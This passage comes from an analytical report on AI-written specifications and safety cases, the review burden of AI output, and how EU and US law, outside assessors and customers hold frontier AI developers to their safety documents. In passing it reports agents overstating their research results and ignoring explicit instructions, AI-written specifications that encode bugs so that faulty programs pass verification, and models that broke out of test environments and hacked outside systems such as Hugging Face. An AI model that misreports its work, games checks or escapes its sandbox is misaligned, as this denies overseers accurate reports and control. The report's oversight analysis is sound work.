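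English worked at least as well as logic on this measure, but formality had an advantage under stricter checks. The English group's success rate fell to 80.0% when AI auditors looked for inputs on which its fixes behaved differently from the known fix. The formal group's success rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points when its programs also had to satisfy the correct specification. The groups faced different checks, so the gap may be exaggerated.

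AI-written specifications can also describe what a program does instead of what it should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on faulty programs. Only about a quarter of those programs received a valid specification that matched the requirement. Some specifications incorporated the bug, so the verifier accepted the faulty program. GPT-5.4-mini produced 17 such specifications in one setting and 21 in another, more than the number that were merely too weak.

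This is a serious problem for the hope that AI will end drift. An agent that updated the session description from the rewritten server would make the description current again, but would also record the programmer's mistake as the intended design.

Some simple checks catch many weak specifications. Ye and colleagues gave each VERINA task examples of wrong answers as well as right ones. The first sorting specification would fail such a test because it accepts an empty list as the sorted version of [3, 1, 1]. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), tests exposed faulty specifications that Claude Opus 4.5 had written and Dafny's verifier had accepted. Li and colleagues also changed programs slightly and checked that the specification rejected the altered versions.

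These checks work best when people already have a correct program or know the right answers. Engineers can list a few outputs that would obviously help someone build a pathogen, but a specification that rejects all of them may still allow a harmful answer nobody thought of.

### AI-written architecture models and safety cases

AI can also draft architecture models, although researchers have published less about this than about verified code. In *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD* (2025), Cervantes, Kazman and Cai had a language model and a human architect work together through an established design method. The resulting designs closely resembled proven ones but met only some of the requirements, and the researchers emphasised that human oversight was needed.

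*Context operations to architecture modelling output from large language models* (2026) describes 20 runs in which language models produced component architectures for a drone. Including corrections, there were 54 architecture models in total. One result looked like a possible design specification but wasn't really a component architecture. The language models did better with fuller background information, but even an acceptable result still needed engineering review.

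*Discovering the Relation Between Architectural Models and Reference Architectures* (2026) tested a method on 64 existing AADL models. A language model matches each component to its counterpart in a reference architecture, and the system then corrects matches that break the architecture's rules. This could save engineers some tedious work, but it doesn't check the AADL models against real systems. Tran and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper on using language models to write AADL for safety-critical software.

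AI that writes specifications weakens the complaint that ADLs take too long to learn. At the financial firm that Woods and Bashroush described, an agent could probably have drafted much of the documentation that development teams were unwilling to write. Someone would still have needed to check it against the production system, and the managers who saw no value in a description might not have given their staff time to do that.

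The experiments on writing safety cases are older. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) compared 32 safety cases written by GPT-4 with two existing ones. *Trusta* (2023) compared AI-written and human-written versions of 57 fragments of assurance cases, and the average similarity in meaning was mostly between 50% and 80%. Current models would probably score higher on both tests.

But similarity to a human-written safety case is a poor measure of quality. An AI system that reproduced the Nimrod safety case perfectly would have listed fire-suppression equipment that did not exist. To correct that error, it would have needed maintenance records, photographs or someone to look inside the aircraft.

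AI may be more useful for comparing a safety case with other evidence. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) is about automatic review of safety cases written in Goal Structuring Notation. An automated reviewer could compare every claim with the engineering records each night, which would address drift more directly than better writing.

### More documents than people can review

If AI writes most specifications, people will have more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer roughly doubled. The share that developers later reversed did not rise, which is encouraging, although this measure misses problems that nobody noticed. Reviewers had more changes to check, and the average review took about a tenth longer after a developer adopted AI.

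*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that had no visible signs of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who had contributed the changes. Among contributors they called "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. AI doesn't fully explain this low rate, because it was only about 50% for the same group before AI agents were in use.

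Reviewing a specification instead of the program may not save much reading. The average specification in Li and Wang's benchmark has 87 lines, about half as many as the Rust program it describes. ShardStore's models were far shorter than its code, but their authors had worked hard to keep them simple.

Reviewers can't rely entirely on an agent's own account of its work either. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that two models overstated their results when writing up their attempts to invent a training method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another experiment, in which agents ignored explicit instructions, including strict limits on the length of their papers.

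People don't have to trust the agent's reasoning if it produces a Lean proof, but the proof may not help them understand the result. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen complained that the written version of one of OpenAI's August proofs buried the important ideas deep in the paper. An engineer who has to change a verified program will have the same difficulty if the only explanation is a proof that nobody has read.

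AI reviewers can reduce this burden, as the CLEVER audit showed. The agents worked separately. Of the 81 entries that the audit counted as faulty, GPT-5.4 found fault with the reference specification in 76, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 62. The agents agreed less often about descriptions with more than one reasonable meaning. All three recognised the ambiguity in only eight of the 13 that the audit identified. In such cases, somebody has to ask the person who wrote the requirement what they meant.

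## Who can make a developer keep a specification: laws, assessors and customers

A company that let an ADL description go out of date broke no law, and outsiders rarely knew the description existed. Frontier AI developers have less freedom. The EU and California require them to write safety documents, external assessors work inside two of the leading companies, and the US government has forced one company to withdraw models it had released.

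### Three laws

These are the main legal duties for developers of the most advanced models, as of December 2026:

| | EU AI Act, for developers that follow its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Main documents | Safety framework and a report on each model | Safety framework, a report on each new model, and summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework and disclosures to the state |
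| Updates | Framework reassessed at least yearly, and reports on the most capable models updated at least every six months, with exceptions | Framework reviewed at least yearly | Broadly as in California |
| Readers | The EU's AI Office in full, the public in summary | The public, except that internal-use summaries go only to the state | The public and the state's financial regulator |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

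The AI Act requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to a summary of the code of practice by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show compliance by following the code or by other means, but regulators presume that those who follow the code are complying. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

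The EU has delayed other parts of the AI Act, but not the duties on frontier developers. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for certain high-risk systems, including those built into regulated products, will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028.

### What the European code asks for

The code's rules on these models are in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the official text. A developer that signs must give the AI Office its unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving it. Before releasing a model, it must also write a Model Report, which includes:

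- a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a "model specification" stating which principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse to help with

The list of conditions could help prevent drift. If a developer argues that a model is safe because classifiers examine every reply, it should list a gap in their coverage as a condition that would undermine the argument. A discovery like Anthropic's, that its classifiers were not running on contractors' conversations, would then oblige the developer to revise its report. But the duty has no effect until somebody notices the gap, and a program that compared the logs every night would detect it much sooner than a six-monthly review.

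The code requires something close to an architecture description. Developers must keep an up-to-date account of how a model fits into larger AI systems, "explaining how software components build or feed into each other". A box-and-line diagram with some prose would meet this requirement. The AI Office sees the account only if it asks, so a developer could let it go out of date for years without anyone outside noticing.

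None of the three laws requires a formal specification. The European "model specification" describes how a model should behave, and OpenAI's Model Spec already covers much of what it must contain. The eight safety measures that the code gives as examples include filtering training data, limiting who can use a model, and techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". That phrase is close to the language of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, but developers are free to choose other measures.

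None of the laws requires a safety case by name either. The European justification comes close, since it must contain a claim, reasons and evidence, and a developer could submit a safety case to meet the requirement. However, the justification doesn't have to show how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion. The thresholds in the framework must be measurable, but the risk estimates can be as loose as "moderate" or "unlikely".

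A developer that signs the code may release a model only if the risks are acceptable, but the developer writes the criteria for "acceptable" and decides whether the model meets them. The AI Office can disagree and demand changes only after reading the developer's report. The developer may submit this report up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version.

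### State laws in the US

Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million can now face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. The developer can still relax a limit in the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before it passed. The changes listed in an analysis for the California Legislature include cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. Lawmakers also exempted assessments of models that developers use internally from the public disclosure rules, so developers send only confidential summaries of them to the state's emergency services office. Much of the worry about AI speeding up AI research concerns these internally used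 models, so the public may never see some of the most relevant assessments.

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the 3% maximum penalty would be $300 million. California's $1 million maximum is less than an hour of that developer's revenue, although the state could seek penalties for several violations at once.

New York's law is similar. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state reduced its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. More promisingly, New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules. It could ask for better-structured documents without a new law, though there is no sign yet that it plans to.

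Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original New York bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Critics make much the same complaint about developers' own frameworks.

### Federal access before release

The US federal government has shown more power over releases than any of these laws, but has published much less about what it expects. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

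That month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to the Lawfare analysis, the result is a licensing system in practice.

*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, a November report by The Information, said officials would not disclose details of the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what tests the government runs, what result would block a release, or whether developers must submit a written safety argument. By contrast, when NASA wrote the safety case for its Arctic flights, it knew what it had to prove to the aviation regulator. AI developers may have learned more in private about what federal officials want. If officials asked for a formal specification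 of, say, who can read a model's weights, developers would have a very strong reason to write one.

### Enforcement so far

European regulators have asked questions but have not announced any fines. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models. Cornelißen (2026), in the German news report *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

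The first serious test of the law concerns models that escaped during testing. Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The office has been asking developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of.

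A developer with a precise rule about network connections could answer the AI Office by showing it the rule and its test results. The AI Office could check much less if the developer offered only prose about "isolated environments".

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

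The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing models when the breaches happened. People familiar with the EU's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned this. The code applies throughout a model's development, before and after release, but it is voluntary, so it can't extend the law.

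Another weakness of the code's deadlines is that they start at discovery, which puts little pressure on a developer to look for incidents. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, but Anthropic found one of its incidents about seven months after it happened. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

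The AI Office also has a small staff. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and McNeil (2026), *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had endorsed a call for 100 people in the safety unit alone. A regulator with few experts may be able to check whether a report arrived on time but not whether it is true. A machine-checkable rule would save some of that work, although somebody would still have to establish that the developer's logs were complete.

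California does not appear to have announced any penalties under SB 53.

### Terms for outside assessors

Assessors who work inside a company can compare its documents with what it does. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

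OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each also works within an agreed scope, and a narrow scope can hide a problem as effectively as a redaction. For example, an assessor that studies how a model behaves in tests might never learn that a safeguard is off for some of the company's contractors.

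Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority, because a bank can't legally send its examiners away. METR works at Anthropic by agreement, and its main power is to publish what it finds.

The European code gives some outside evaluators firmer terms. Developers that sign must generally have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is about as safe as an existing one or they searched and found no qualified evaluators. After release, they must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. However, most of these evaluators will study the model and won't see as much of the company as METR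 did.

Redactions often leave readers unable to judge how much the missing evidence matters. Formal specifications could help a little. For example, METR could check a developer's classifier records and publish only the number of replies that no classifier had examined, which would reveal almost nothing confidential. Readers would still have to trust METR that the records were complete, but they would know exactly what it had checked. Formal specifications would help much less with disputed estimates such as the research speedup.

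### Customers, insurers and investors

The US Army and the large carmakers could demand architecture models from their suppliers. Without a safety case, a bank could likewise refuse to give an AI agent access to customers' accounts, and an insurer could refuse to cover the agent. No bank or insurer appears to have made such a demand publicly, though their private contracts may contain one.

In the EU, companies that build products on someone else's model have a right to information about it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that all developers of general-purpose models must document certain information and provide it to the authorities or to these companies. A company that thinks the documentation is inadequate can complain to the AI Office. Such complaints are useful because a customer may discover a mistake that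 a regulator would miss. For example, a company whose medical assistant relies on a model's refusal to answer certain questions will soon notice if the refusals stop. But it can only complain that the documentation is wrong if the documentation clearly stated what the model would refuse.

Investors have also affected what developers write, as in Anthropic's securities filing about its research speedup, but no investor is publicly known to have made a formal specification or safety case a condition of investing.

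### Precise promises in court

A precise promise makes it easier for others to prove that a developer broke it. Suppose a developer's Californian framework contains the sentence "A classifier examines every reply before it leaves our servers." If the logs contain 40 replies that no classifier examined, the state has a strong case that the developer failed to follow its framework. If the developer had written "We apply appropriate safeguards to replies", the state would first have to argue about what was appropriate. A formal version of the classifier sentence would be riskier still, because a program could list the violations. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend the vague sentence.

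A recent lawsuit gives developers another reason to be careful about what they write. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. It is too early to tell whether the suit will succeed, but the plaintiffs were able to cite these warnings even though they were broad public statements and far vaguer than a formal specification. The suit may encourage developers to say less about danger, which would be worse for safety than a vague framework.

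Precision can also protect a developer that keeps its promises. If the classifier check passes every night, the developer has dated evidence that it followed its framework, and it needn't defend itself against a definition of "appropriate" that somebody proposes after an accident. California's ban on misleading statements exempts those a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A record of regular checks would help show both.

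This is a good argument, but mainly for promises that a developer is confident of keeping. A developer can be fairly sure that it controls who reads the weights, so a precise rule about access carries little legal risk. It can be much less sure that its model will never help someone build a pathogen. Even with a workable definition of "material help", a precise promise would expose it to penalties for failures it could not prevent. The law may therefore encourage developers to be precise about the easier problems and vague about the most dangerous ones. In Europe, a developer that follows the code is presumed to comply, and the code accepts prose, so writing anything more exact adds little legal protection.

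Lawmakers could reduce the disadvantage of writing precise rules by treating a breach more leniently if the developer's own automatic check found it and the developer reported it promptly. A developer with a precise rule would then be better off than one with a vague rule and the same fault, at least if someone was likely to discover the fault anyway.

Competition also tempts developers to be vague. Writing a specification and connecting it to the company's systems takes skilled people, and a failed check can delay a release while a rival goes ahead. A law that applies to every large developer should help, because competitors could no longer get ahead by skipping the work. The current laws only partly achieve this, because they require every large developer to have a framework but leave each company to choose most of its own limits. The company with the least demanding framework can still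 release first.
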